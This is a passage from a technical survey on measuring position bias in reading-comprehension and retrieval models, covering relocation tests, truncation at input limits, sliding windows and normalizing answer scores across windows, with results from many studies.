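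Khan and T separated length from position by building each document around a short piece of evidence. In one series they kept the evidence 100 tokens from the start and added text after it, so only the length changed. In another they kept it at the end, so its distance from the start grew with the document. A version of their model trained on long documents did about as well on 2,000-token documents as on 400-token ones when the evidence was near the start, but did much worse on the longer documents when the evidence was at the end.

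For a dataset that already exists, the standard remedy is to compare questions from documents of similar length. Zeng and colleagues sort the questions into four groups by document length, each 512 tokens wide, and divide each group into 20 equal-width bins by the answer's fractional position. Yu and colleagues wanted training sets with an even mix of lengths and positions, but their pool had 105,652 questions about the opening segments of the shortest articles and only 8,189 about the middle segments of the longest. They took the same number of questions from every length group, using the size of the smallest cell as the limit.

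Comparing answer positions within each question type and length group requires a lot of data. Five question types, four length groups and five positions make 100 cells. SQuAD's 10,570 development questions would leave about 106 in each on average, and far fewer in the cells for late answers in long paragraphs. The method also corrects only for the factors the tester measured. For example, grouping by length and type won't correct for the facts at the end of an article being more obscure or sharing fewer words with the question, as they may.

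### Moving the answer

A relocation test uses the same question at every answer position, so differences between questions don't affect the comparison. The tester places the passage that answers the question among passages that don't, then runs the model several times, moving the answer passage each time. The question, the passages and the total length stay the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the position of the answer passage.

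The best-known example is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which used 2,655 Natural Questions queries whose answers came from a Wikipedia paragraph. For each query, a search system found *distractors*, which are other Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens that were relevant to the query but didn't contain the answer. Each input had 10, 20 or 30 passages, made up of the answer passage and distractors, and the researchers varied the position of the answer passage. Liu and colleagues argue that anyone who claims that a model makes good use of long inputs should show that it scores nearly the same at its best and worst answer positions.

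Li and colleagues give a formal version. Let $x_\pi$ be the input with its passages in the order $\pi$, and $M$ the score for an answer, such as exact match. A model $f$ has no position bias if, for any two orders $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$\sum_x M\big(f(x_\pi), y^*\big) \approx \sum_x M\big(f(x_{\pi'}), y^*\big)$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer. The two sides are totals over the dataset, so the model may still change its answer to individual questions.

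### Controls

Relocation tests include two extra runs, one in which the model can't read the passage containing the answer and one in which it reads only that passage. Without these runs, the curve of accuracy by answer position means little.

The *no-evidence floor* is a model's score when the answer passage is missing. A generative model may still answer many questions correctly from what it learned in training. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly without any documents. Extractive readers can only return words from the text, so their floor mostly measures how often the answer string also occurs in a distractor.

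Testers should measure the floor, meaning the model's accuracy when the evidence is out of view, because it may not equal chance. In that condition, the released version of Khan and T's model scored 26.4%, compared with 27.0% for random guessing and 35.6% for always giving each question's most common label. The overall figure is close to chance only by coincidence. On a three-way sentiment question, the model gave the same answer to 91% of the texts that had no evidence, so its score depended on how often that answer was right.

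The *evidence-only ceiling* is a model's score when the input contains only the answer passage. For GPT-3.5-Turbo it was 88.3%, so reading the documents could add at most about 32 points, and the effect of position normally falls within that range. The ceiling also identifies models that can't do the task. The smallest Transformer that Behera and colleagues tested had a ceiling of 0.9%, so its nearly flat position curve doesn't show whether it reads all positions equally well.

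Behera and colleagues added three checks on the test itself, using 200 questions and one Transformer:

- They used a "sham" answer passage, which apparently means moving a passage without the answer through the same places. The difference between start and middle was 0.5 points, with an interval from about −3 to +4, so the procedure didn't create a gap by itself.
- They shuffled the distractors, which changed average accuracy by at most 2.3 points.
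- They ran a task on which they expected a large effect, looking up a value in a long list of keys and values, and found a difference of 38 points between the edges and the middle. A test that missed this would not have been worth much.

Distractors can also contain an acceptable answer that the annotators didn't list. This was true of a small number of Liu and colleagues' passages, so they repeated the experiment on unambiguous questions and got similar results.

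### Paired intervals

The tester tries each question with its answer at every position, and can then measure how often the model gets the same question right at one position and wrong at another. Many questions are easy or hard wherever the answer is, and these don't affect the comparison.

Suppose a model answers the same 800 questions twice, scoring 60% with the evidence at the start of the document and 55% with it in the middle. It answers 60 questions correctly only when the evidence is at the start and 20 only when it is in the middle, and the other 720 have the same result both times. Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 9.8 points for the 5-point difference. Comparing the two results for each question narrows the interval to about 2.8 to 7.2 points.

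Behera and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in primacy and recency. Each question has ten results, one for each position of the answer passage. They drew questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's ten results together, computed primacy and recency, and repeated this 10,000 times. Drawing the 8,000 results separately would have ignored the pairing between results for the same question.

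Testing several models and several measures also raises the chance that one result looks significant by luck. Behera and colleagues corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less, and so on. In one comparison between two models, the interval for the difference in recency ran from −0.055 to −0.001, just excluding zero, but the corrected p-value was 0.089 and they didn't count it as an effect. They also set aside 1,855 of the 2,655 questions, which they haven't used yet, so that a later study can check results found on the other 800.

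These intervals only account for uncertainty from the choice of questions. A different prompt or a second training run of the same model could shift the curve beyond them, and Khan and T trained only one copy of each fine-tuned model.

### What relocation costs in realism

In a real article, a paragraph near the end that contains the answer may refer to "the second attack" or "her brother" and rely on earlier paragraphs to explain them. Moving it to the top makes it harder to understand, which may itself lower the score. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using short passages from separate sources, but the result is more like a page of search results than a long document.

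Accuracy also depends on the filler text around the evidence. When Khan and T surrounded their evidence with 800 tokens of office notices, the released model scored 52%. It scored 57% with encyclopedia sentences and 42% with texts from the model's other tasks. Changing only the filler therefore shifted accuracy by up to 15 points, which is more than many of the gaps between answer positions.

Distractors in practice can also be more misleading than those in a test. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, studied systems that search for passages and pass them to a language model. For more than 60% of queries, the top ten search results included at least one highly distracting passage. A model that neglects a position misses the misleading passages there as well as the useful ones, and the two effects largely offset each other. The study found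 that position made only a marginal difference, and that arranging the passages to suit the model's position preferences worked no better than shuffling them.

A relocation test also gives every position equal weight, although real answers cluster in some parts of a document. The tester can correct for this by weighting the accuracy at each position by the share of real answers found there. Reader C, with 80% accuracy at the start, 60% in the middle and 75% at the end, would score about 74% on a collection with 60% of its answers at the start, 25% in the middle and 15% at the end. That is about 6 points lower than if it were as accurate everywhere as at the start.

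## Truncation of answers beyond the input limit

When a document is longer than a model's input limit, the simplest solution is to keep the beginning and drop the rest. The network produces no vectors for the dropped tokens, so they have no start or end scores, and the model can't return a span that contains them. For a model with a 512-token limit, a document whose only answer is at token 600 is the same as a document with no answer.

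*Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026), a review of search in specialist fields such as law, describes truncating documents to their first 512 tokens as the most common way to rank long ones. Truncation at this length can affect most of a collection. *Comparing representations of long clinical texts for the task of patient note-identification* (2025) found that 84% of 33,660 physicians' notes from MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records, were longer than 512 tokens.

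### The cost of a cut

Let $r$ be the share of test questions whose answer lies inside the part that the model reads. Overall accuracy is then

$$A = r\,A_{\text{in}} + (1-r)\,A_{\text{out}}$$

where $A_{\text{in}}$ is the accuracy on those questions and $A_{\text{out}}$ the accuracy on the rest. The formula has the same form as the one for early and late answers, but here $A_{\text{out}}$ is predictable. It is the no-evidence floor, which for a multiple-choice model can be close to the accuracy of guessing.

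For an extractive reader, $A_{\text{out}}$ is zero if $r$ counts every question whose answer string occurs anywhere in the kept text, because the reader can only return words from that text. Then $A = r\,A_{\text{in}}$, and $r$ is the ceiling, the score a perfect reader would get on the shortened documents. Dividing the measured score $A$ by $r$ gives $A_{\text{in}}$, the accuracy on the reachable questions. If $r$ counts only the questions whose labeled span is in the kept text, $A_{\text{out}}$ can be above zero, since the same string may also occur earlier in the document.

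### The TriviaQA baseline of 2017

Joshi and colleagues gave BiDAF only the first 800 words of each TriviaQA document, though the documents averaged 2,895 words. When they tried splitting documents into smaller pieces, accuracy fell, which they attributed to most pieces not containing the answer. To save training time, they trained only on documents where the answer appeared in the first 400 tokens.

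They reported a ceiling next to each score. On the development questions with Wikipedia documents, the answer string occurred in the kept text for 82.55% of questions, and BiDAF got 40.26% exact match. Its accuracy on the reachable questions was therefore

$$A_{\text{in}} = \frac{40.26}{82.55} = 48.8\%$$

If BiDAF had been as accurate on the 17.45% of questions whose answers were cut off as it was on the rest, it would have scored 48.8% overall, so truncation lowered its score by about 8.5 points. This probably overestimates the loss, since reading the full documents would also have given the model more text to search. The model also answered more than half of the reachable questions incorrectly. On the subset where a person had confirmed that the documents contained the evidence, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 47.47 / 90.23 = 52.6% on reachable questions.

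Truncation removed nearly three quarters of the average document but made only about a sixth of the questions unanswerable. This is mostly because the labels on TriviaQA's Wikipedia articles mark the first occurrence of the answer, which is usually in the preface.

Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 100 of BiDAF's wrong answers and attributed 15 to an answer outside the clipped document. The ceiling implies a higher share, 29%, because 17.45% of all questions couldn't be answered from the clipped document and BiDAF got 59.74% wrong. The two figures probably differ because the reviewers attributed another 19 errors to insufficient evidence. In some of those, the answer string may have occurred only late in the document, in a passage that didn't support it.

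Accuracy can also vary with position inside the limit, so $A_{\text{in}}$ is an average. Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *A Frustratingly Easy Improvement for Position Embeddings via Random Padding*, trained BERT on TriviaQA's Wikipedia documents and grouped its F1 by where in the 512-token input the predicted answer started:

| Start of the predicted answer | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Tokens 0–127 | 65.4% |
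| Tokens 128–255 | 58.5% |
| Tokens 256–383 | 57.4% |
| Tokens 384–511 | 57.0% |

Tao and colleagues suspect that the later position vectors got too little training. Short inputs leave the end of the sequence empty, so the last vector was updated in only 62.58% of training steps. They admit that comparing the groups isn't strictly fair, because each contains different questions. The score drops by about 8 points between the first and last quarters, which is small next to the fall to zero that truncation causes at token 512.

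### The same question with and without the cut

In *Hierarchical multimodal transformers for Multi-Page DocVQA*, Tito, Karatzas and Valveny (2022) started from questions about single scanned pages and added the neighboring pages, up to 20 pages per document. They then tested each model on the same questions with either the answer page alone or the text of the whole document, cut off at the model's input limit.

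| Model | Input limit (tokens) | Accuracy, answer page only | Accuracy, whole document | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 512 | 39.8% | 27.4% | 69% |
| LayoutLMv3 | 512 | 58.8% | 38.5% | 65% |
| T5 | 512 | 59.0% | 41.8% | 71% |
| Longformer | 4,096 | 52.5% | 43.9% | 84% |
| Big Bird | 4,096 | 55.3% | 41.1% | 74% |

The documents average 2,027 tokens. The three models with a 512-token limit lost about a third of their accuracy, and T5 answered well when the answer fit in its input and failed when it didn't. Longformer, whose limit is eight times higher, lost a sixth. The extra text itself causes some of each loss, so the table gives an upper bound on the loss from truncation.

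Big Bird has the same input limit as Longformer but lost more accuracy. Tito and colleagues attribute this to the version they used, in which the question's words don't attend to the whole document, so the link between question and answer weakens as they get further apart. A higher limit lets the input include later answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can use them.

### Why truncation can look harmless

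If nearly all the relevant text comes early, $r$ is close to 1 and truncation hardly changes the score. In *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding*, Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2022) tested more than 20 models that rank documents by relevance to a search query, comparing each with a baseline that read at most the first 512 tokens. On the standard test collections, the best long-document model beat its truncated counterpart by an average of only 5% and took 2.5 times as long to run.

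They found that 85.9% of relevant passages in MS MARCO started within the first 477 tokens of the document, as did 83.8% in the snippets that students had judged for Hofstätter, Zlabinger and colleagues. Fewer passages ended that early (71.0% in MS MARCO), so truncating there would cut through the relevant passage in roughly one document in seven.

To test the models without this skew, Boytsov and colleagues built a collection in which no relevant passage starts before token 512. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the relevant document's position in the ranking. Putting 100 candidates in random order gives a score of 0.052.

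| Model | Trained on MS MARCO only | After further training on the new collection |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first 512 tokens | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| Longformer, first 512 tokens | 0.017 | 0.091 |
| Longformer, longer input | 0.233 | 0.399 |

Before further training, the truncated models did worse than random order, probably because they favored documents whose openings resembled the query, and the relevant documents had no such openings. Further training raised them to only 0.09 because their input still lacked the relevant passage. Longformer's two rows differ only in how much of the document the model read. On the standard collections, the same difference changed performance by 3.6%.

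### The Laya study

In November 2026, Khan and T tested Laya, a multiple-choice model. Because Laya chooses among options, it can guess correctly even when truncation removes the answer. An extractive model has to pick one span out of thousands and almost never guesses correctly, so its accuracy would drop more for answers beyond the input limit.

Laya reads the question, the options and the text as one sequence. With a limit of 512 tokens, the room for the text is

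$$\text{room} = 512 - \text{head} - 1$$

where the head is the question and its options, and the last token is a separator. The heads in the study took 26 to 67 tokens. Laya allows up to 192, which would leave only 319 tokens for the text. The software drops whatever doesn't fit from the end. The limit is a setting, and the underlying encoder, ModernBERT, learned from sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, so a user can raise it.

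Khan and T took 177 short texts with known labels, such as a customer comment and its sentiment. They placed each one at a chosen distance from the start of an 1,800-token document and filled the rest with office notices. They tested limits of 512, 768, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens on three versions of the model:

- the released version;
- a version with further training on 2,818 short texts;
- a version with the same training plus 761 long copies, which hid a short text at a random place in 100 to 900 words of office notices.

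The documents are synthetic. A language model wrote the short texts and their labels, and the filler came from a pool of 62 sentences. The software determines the token at which the input is truncated, so that point would be the same for real documents, but the effect of filler on accuracy may well differ.

The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the versions, with 177 requests in each cell.

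| Evidence starts at token | Released, limit 512 | Released, limit 2,048 | Long-trained, limit 512 | Long-trained, limit 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 60 | 77 | 84 |
| 100 | 33 | 38 | 67 | 74 |
| 400 | 36 | 40 | 75 | 76 |
| 500 | 27 | 36 | 28 | 69 |
| 800 | 27 | 36 | 28 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 33 | 28 | 53 |
| 1,500 | 27 | 33 | 28 | 53 |

With a 512-token limit, the long-trained version's accuracy fell from 75% to 28% as the answer's position moved from token 400 to token 500. Across all limits, when the answer was beyond the limit, the released version scored 26.4%, the same as its accuracy without the evidence, and both retrained versions scored 27.2%. Guessing gives 27.0%.

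Scores drop steeply at the input limit but not all at once, because the cut can fall in the middle of the evidence. When Khan and T gradually moved the evidence across the cut, the long-trained version scored 28% with none of the evidence inside the limit, 48% with 40% inside and 76% with all of it inside.

The released version lost much more accuracy before the cut than at it. It scored 60% when the evidence opened the document and 38% when 100 tokens of filler came first, even when the input limit was high enough for it to read everything. Khan and T think the model may judge the text as a whole, so that a document made up mostly of office notices looks unremarkable, but they didn't test this. The model's accuracy was only about 12 points higher on evidence it could read than on evidence it couldn't, so the drop at the cut looks small in its accuracy curve.

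Truncation can also change which of two conflicting statements a model follows. Khan and T joined pairs of texts with opposite sentiment, separated by 900 tokens of filler. The released version followed the first text in 71% of pairs when it could read both, and in 84% when the 512-token limit cut off the second. Truncation could similarly lead a model to rely on an earlier error that a report corrects near its end.

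### No warning from the model's confidence

Many systems accept an answer only if the model gives it a high enough probability. This threshold doesn't protect against truncation. For the released version, the average probability of the chosen answer was 0.57 whether the evidence was beyond the input limit or within it.

Khan and T also computed the AUROC, here the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen request with readable evidence than to one without it. A value of 0.5 means the probability carries no information. The AUROC was 0.50 for the released version, 0.53 for the short-trained version and 0.55 for the long-trained one. The model computes its probabilities from the shortened text, and nothing in that text indicates that more followed.

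The long-trained version was the most accurate but also the most misleading. With a threshold of 0.9, it accepted 69% of its answers when it had read the evidence, and 18% of those were wrong. When the evidence was beyond the cut, it still accepted 59%, and 65% of those were wrong. A developer who chose the threshold on short test documents would therefore expect about 18% of accepted answers to be wrong, but would get about 65% on long documents with evidence beyond the cut.

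Laya's software records whether it shortened a text. It flags every cut, whether or not the lost part was relevant. In the experiment, two thirds of the flagged requests had their evidence fully inside the limit. That share depends on how the researchers built the test, so it is a poor guide to real documents. Khan and T recommend rereading flagged texts with a higher limit or another method.

None of the 1,221 held-out texts in the original data exceeded the input limit, so a normal test on that data would not have revealed the truncation problem.

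### Raising the limit, retraining and scanning

The truncation formula predicts how much a higher limit should help. Of the ten places where Khan and T put the evidence, a 512-token limit reaches five and a 2,048-token limit reaches all ten. Half of the requests therefore move from $A_{\text{out}}$ to $A_{\text{in}}$, and accuracy should rise by half the difference between the two:

| Version | Accuracy at limit 2,048 | Accuracy beyond the cut | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
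|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 39.2% | 26.4% | 6.4 points | 6.2 points |
| Short-trained | 39.8% | 27.2% | 6.3 points | 3.4 points |
| Long-trained | 70.5% | 27.2% | 21.7 points | 21.6 points |

The prediction assumes that a version is as accurate on evidence inside the 512-token limit as it is on evidence at all ten places with the higher limit. This roughly holds for the released version (about 40% against 39.2%) and the long-trained one (about 70% against 70.5%). The short-trained version scored about 46% on evidence inside the 512-token limit but only 39.8% over all ten places with the higher limit, so it gained less than predicted.

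Further training on long documents improved accuracy on readable evidence by 27.6 points over the short-trained version, but accuracy on evidence beyond the cut by only 0.1 points. The gain depended on the filler in a second test, where every version could read the whole text. There, this training added 19.2 points with office notices, which were also used in training, and 13.2 points with encyclopedia sentences, which were not. It added nothing with filler from Laya's other tasks, which resembles the evidence.

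The benefit also faded beyond the training length. The long-trained version was trained with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and its accuracy dropped to 53% for evidence at tokens 1,000 and 1,500, although all of that evidence fit within its input. Khan and T didn't test adding the same number of short copies, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from length alone.

A user who can't retrain the model can choose which part of the document it reads. On documents of 1,000 and 1,800 tokens, the released version scored as follows:

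| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First tokens only (the default) | 28% |
| Last tokens only | 32% |
| Half from the start, half from the end | 34% |
| Sentences sharing the most informative words with the question | 32% |
| Whole document, limit 2,048 | 33% |
| Overlapping windows of 312 tokens | 40% |

The window scan, which keeps the most confident answer, beat the higher limit by 7.8 points, although both methods covered the whole text. Khan and T think short windows help because they contain less filler to distract the model. This is plausible, as the scan's accuracy hardly varied with the position of the evidence. The scan needed 6 passes through the model for the shorter documents and 11 for the longer ones. Khan and T didn't test scanning on the long-trained version, which benefits far more from a high limit and may not need scanning.

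Raising the limit adds little processing time when most texts are short, because the model processes only the tokens it receives. One short text took 113 milliseconds at a limit of 512 tokens and 112 at 4,096. Eight texts that filled the window took 206 milliseconds at 512 and 1,205 at 2,048.

### A collection where no document fits

*ItColBERT* (Nello, 2026) describes an Italian search model that stores a vector for each token of a document and scores the document by matching each word of the query to its most similar token. While looking for the cause of a weak result, Nello found that the model truncated each document to its first 512 tokens, so words after that could never match.

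Nello tested the model on four collections, and it did worst on MLDR-it, which contains 10,000 long documents. Two rounds of extra training didn't help. He then counted tokens and found that every document in MLDR-it exceeded the model's 512-token limit, with a median length of 2,666 tokens, so the model had encoded only 20.2% of the collection's text. In the other three collections, between 0% and 1.4% of documents exceeded the limit.

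Without retraining, Nello split each document into 2,000-character pieces that overlapped by 200 characters, and gave the document the score of its highest-scoring piece. He measured nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results.

| Method | nDCG@10 on MLDR-it |
|---|---|
| ItColBERT, first 512 tokens | 0.4008 |
| ItColBERT, document in pieces | 0.4610 |
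| BM25, full text | 0.4850 |
| BM25, first 4,000 characters | 0.4487 |

BM25, an older method that matches words, has no input limit, so the original comparison was between a method that read whole documents and one that read a fifth of the text. Splitting the documents closed about 70% of the gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The improvement of 0.06 has a wide 95% interval, from 0.01 to 0.11, because the collection has only 200 queries.

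Nello also trained two models on the same 500,000 examples, one with a limit of 512 tokens and one with 1,024. In the long-document half of this data, the passage the query was based on started after token 512 in 30.7% of cases. When he split the test documents into pieces, the two models scored 0.4576 and 0.4544. A limit of 1,024 tokens covers less than 40% of a median MLDR-it document, so training with the longer limit could do little about the text that was cut off.

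Splitting increased the time needed to index and search the collection from 148 to 999 seconds, and memory use from about 4 to 26 gigabytes. ItColBERT ranks documents and doesn't answer questions. A document can rank well because its opening reveals its topic, so truncation probably hurts a reading-comprehension model that has to find one specific fact more than it hurts a search model.

### Limits in newer models

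Newer language models accept far longer inputs, but some tasks still exceed the limit. *Beyond Isolated Dots* (2025) asked models to build tables from sets of source documents and recorded where each correct value first appeared. In the financial tasks, 19.0% of the values first appeared after token 128,000, and 9.9% after token 256,000. In the academic, legal and medical tasks, nearly all first appeared before token 128,000. The best model reached an F1 of only 42.7% on table cells, so truncation explains just part of the errors.

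An input limit may also count page images instead of tokens. In *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models from Google and OpenAI the same documents as page images or as extracted text. Because of the providers' limits, they sent at most 50 page images per request. For documents of up to 50 pages, images gave more accurate answers than text at every length. Accuracy with images fell to about 42% for documents of 100 to 150 pages and 39% for longer ones, while accuracy with the full text stayed near 58%. A quarter of the documents in the collection had more than 50 pages, and including them lowered overall accuracy with images by about 4 to 6 points.

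## Sliding windows and answers at their edges

A system can read a long document in overlapping windows instead of cutting it off at the input limit, as in the scan that Khan and T ran on Laya. Google's (2018) code for running BERT on SQuAD starts a new window every 128 tokens. The model reads each window separately, with the question in front, and scores the spans in it. The program then returns the span from any window with the highest sum of start and end scores.

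By default, a window in this code has 384 tokens, including the question and three marker tokens. Alberti and colleagues used 512-token windows on Natural Questions, also with a stride of 128, and got an average of 30 windows per question. If a document has $N$ tokens, each window holds $K$ tokens of it and the stride is $S$, the number of windows is

$$\left\lceil \frac{N-K}{S} \right\rceil + 1$$

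where the brackets mean rounding up. A document of 2,622 tokens, the TriviaQA average, needs 19 windows of 384 tokens.

Rounding down the number of windows would lose the end of the document. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a 1,000-token text split into six 200-token windows with a stride of 150. The sixth window ends at token 950, so the model would miss an answer in the last 50 tokens. Google's code avoids this by adding windows until one reaches the end.

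### An answer at tokens 380 to 386

Suppose that each window holds 384 tokens of the document, the stride is 128, and the answer occupies tokens 380 to 386, counting from 0. Four windows contain some of it:

| Window | Answer tokens inside | Tokens before the answer | Tokens after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–383 | 380–383 | 380 | 0 |
| 128–511 | all seven | 252 | 125 |
| 256–639 | all seven | 124 | 253 |
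| 384–767 | 384–386 | 0 | 381 |

Without overlap, only the first and last of these windows would exist, and neither would hold the whole answer. The model could at best return tokens 380 to 383. If every token is a word, that scores 0 on exact match and 0.73 on F1.

Even when windows overlap, the model may prefer a fragment from one of the outer windows. Google's code prevents this with a rule called maximum context. For each token, it counts the context tokens to the left and right in each window and takes the smaller count. It accepts an answer starting at that token only from the window where this smaller count is highest. For token 380, the smaller count is 3 in the first window, 131 in the second and 124 in the third, so an answer starting there can come only from the second window. The rule also rejects the fragment that starts at token 384 in the last window, because that token has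 no context to its left there.

The question also takes up space. With a 14-token question and three markers, a 384-token window holds only 367 tokens of text. The first window ends at token 366, before the answer begins, and the third window becomes the best one for token 380 because it has 124 tokens of context on the shorter side, compared with 114 in the second.

Some window will hold the whole answer if the answer is no longer than $K - S + 1$ tokens, or 257 here, and Google's code limits answers to 30 tokens. Away from the two ends of the document, every token has at least 128 tokens on each side in its best window. The windows therefore provide enough context, but the model still has to pick the right one.

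### Accuracy near the edge

Gong and colleagues ran BERT-large on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, and plotted F1 against the distance between the center of the answer and the center of the window. F1 was highest at a distance of zero and fell as the distance grew. Within 80 tokens, the windows still contained 99% of the answers in full, so missing answer words can't explain most of that fall. They attribute it to the loss of relevant context on one side of the answer. At a distance of 96 tokens, which puts the center of the answer at the edge of a window with 192 tokens of text, more than half of the predicted spans were incomplete.

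Wang, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-passage BERT*, tested overlapping passages on OpenSQuAD, a version of SQuAD in which the system has to find the answer anywhere in Wikipedia. When they split articles into separate 100-word passages, the model reached 35.7% EM and 45.7% F1. With a stride of 50 words, so that each passage shared half its text with the next, it reached 40.4% and 49.8%. They attribute the gain to overlap preserving context that answers near a boundary would otherwise lose. Overlap also changes which passages the search engine finds, which may explain some of the gain.

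A longer input limit doesn't remove the problem. *Toward General Semantic Chunking* (2026) describes a model that reads about 13,000 tokens at once and divides documents into topics. It still splits the few longer documents into windows that overlap by about 10%, because its predictions are unstable near a window's edge.

### More overlap is not always better

A shorter stride often doesn't raise accuracy, even though it puts more answers near the center of some window. Gong and colleagues trained BERT with strides of 16, 32, 64 and 128 tokens and tested each version with the same four strides. The version trained with a stride of 64 did best on both CoQA and QuAC, another conversational dataset. On QuAC it scored 61.4% F1 when tested with a stride of 64 or 128, and 61.0% with 16 or 32.

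They suggest two reasons. The model is bad at choosing among answers from many windows, and training with a short stride distorts the data by producing far more examples from long documents than from short ones.

In *Frustratingly Easy Natural Question Answering* (2019), Pan, Chakravarti and colleagues found that lengthening the stride from 128 to 192 tokens raised short-answer F1 on Natural Questions by 0.9 points and also cut training time. Even longer strides lowered F1.

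In document search, the effect of overlap can be erratic. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) tested chunks of 1,024 tokens. An overlap of 256 tokens lowered the average score from 81.92 to 70.79, mostly because of one test with a key hidden in texts of more than 4,000 tokens. With an overlap of 512 tokens, the score was 80.78, but the running time nearly doubled.

### Letting the model choose its windows

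Gong and colleagues replaced the fixed stride with steps the model learns to choose. The model always starts at the top of the document, and after each window it picks the next step from a short list. For CoQA, the options were 16 tokens back, or 16, 32, 64 or 128 forward. In one of their examples, the answer was near the right edge of the first window. The model moved forward 128 tokens, which put the answer near the left edge, and then moved back 16.

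The model also passes information from window to window. BERT produces a vector that represents the whole window, and a recurrent layer mixes it with the vector from the windows before. From this mixed vector the model computes $q_c$, the estimated probability that window $c$ contains an answer. The score of a span is then

$$p_{\text{start}} \times p_{\text{end}} \times q_c$$

In the example, $q_c$ was 0.24 for the first window, 0.87 for the second and 0.90 for the third.

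Nobody labels the right steps, so the model learns them by reinforcement learning, from a reward

$$R_c = q_c\, r_c + (1 - q_c)\, R_{c+1}$$

Here $r_c$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct span, or zero if the window doesn't contain the whole answer. $R_{c+1}$ is the reward from the next window onward. A step is therefore rewarded if the model can find the answer in the window it leads to or in a later one.

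The table gives F1 for the ordinary BERT reader, for a version with the recurrent layer but fixed steps, and for the full method.

| Input length (tokens) | CoQA: BERT | CoQA: fixed steps | CoQA: full method | QuAC: BERT | QuAC: fixed steps | QuAC: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 72.8 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 34.5 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| 256 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 55.2 |
| 384 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 56.7 | 56.2 | 59.9 |
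| 512 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 62.0 |

The gains are large for short windows and small at 512 tokens, where most of these documents fit in a single window. On TriviaQA, where documents are much longer, the method raised F1 from 61.3% to 62.9%.

The recurrent layer and the learned steps helped at different input lengths. On QuAC with 192-token inputs, the method gained 17 points, 14 of them without learned steps. The span probabilities depend only on the current window, so the recurrent layer can change the answer only by changing which window is chosen. Much of the loss at 192 tokens therefore probably came from choosing the wrong window. At 256 and 384 tokens, nearly all of the gain on QuAC came from the learned steps. With 256-token inputs, these steps also raised the share of windows that held a complete answer from 54.0% to 73.1% on CoQA and from 34.1% to 44.9% on QuAC.

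### Why scores from different windows do not compare

Choosing the highest score only makes sense if scores are comparable across windows. Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, give two reasons why they may not be. They worked with separate paragraphs, but both reasons apply equally to windows.

When a model applies the softmax to each window separately, adding the same number to every score in a window leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ordinary training depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't prevent the model from giving all the tokens in one window higher scores than all the tokens in another.

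The second reason is that many models are trained only on text that contains an answer. Such a model can succeed by finding a phrase of the right type, since there is usually only one plausible candidate. In text without the answer, it will still pick a phrase of that type with high confidence. For a SQuAD question about who Warsz was, Clark and Gardner's model found the right answer, a nobleman, in one paragraph, but it was more confident about "Maria Sklodowska - Curie" in another paragraph, on famous people born in Warsaw.

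Comparing probabilities instead of raw scores doesn't help. Take two windows of four tokens each and look only at the start scores:

| | Start scores | Highest probability within the window | Highest probability across both windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window with the answer | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Window without the answer | 2, −2, −2, −2 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

Suppose the correct start token scores 4 in one window and a wrong token scores 2 in a second window. Comparing probabilities computed within each window selects the wrong token, because no other token in its window scores close to it. The correct token has the higher raw score, but only by luck. The model could have added 5 to every score in the second window without changing the probabilities there, and the wrong token would then have had the higher raw score, 7.

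Clark and Gardner's solution is *shared normalization*. The model still reads each paragraph separately, but in training a single softmax covers all the paragraphs sampled from the same document. If $s_{k,t}$ is the start score of token $t$ in paragraph $k$, the model's probability for an answer starting there is

$$\frac{e^{s_{k,t}}}{\sum_{m}\sum_{u} e^{s_{m,u}}}$$

with the sums running over every token $u$ of every sampled paragraph $m$. In the example, separate training gives a loss of 0.36 whether or not the second window's scores are 5 points too high. With shared normalization, the loss is 0.46 for the scores in the table and 3.12 for the inflated ones, so training pushes the inflated scores down.

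They tested this on SQuAD by joining all the paragraphs from an article into one document. The ordinary model's F1 dropped quickly once it read more than two paragraphs. The model with shared normalization kept improving and reached 72.4% with 15 paragraphs, and it was the only one of their models that didn't get worse with many paragraphs. When both models received the correct paragraph, the model with shared normalization scored slightly lower, at 80.2% compared with 80.8%. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with BERT. F1 fell as the model read more passages without a shared softmax, but with one it rose until about ten passages and then leveled off.

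Alberti and colleagues instead score a span by its start and end scores minus the scores of the "no answer" marker in the same window. If the model raises every score in a window by the same amount, the difference stays the same. The marker needs training on windows without an answer, which made up about 98% of their Natural Questions windows. They kept only one in 50 of these so that windows with and without an answer were about equally common. Pan and colleagues later gained 0.8 points of F1 by keeping 1% of the windows without an answer for questions that had an answer on the page and 4% for those that didn't.

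### More windows, more wrong candidates

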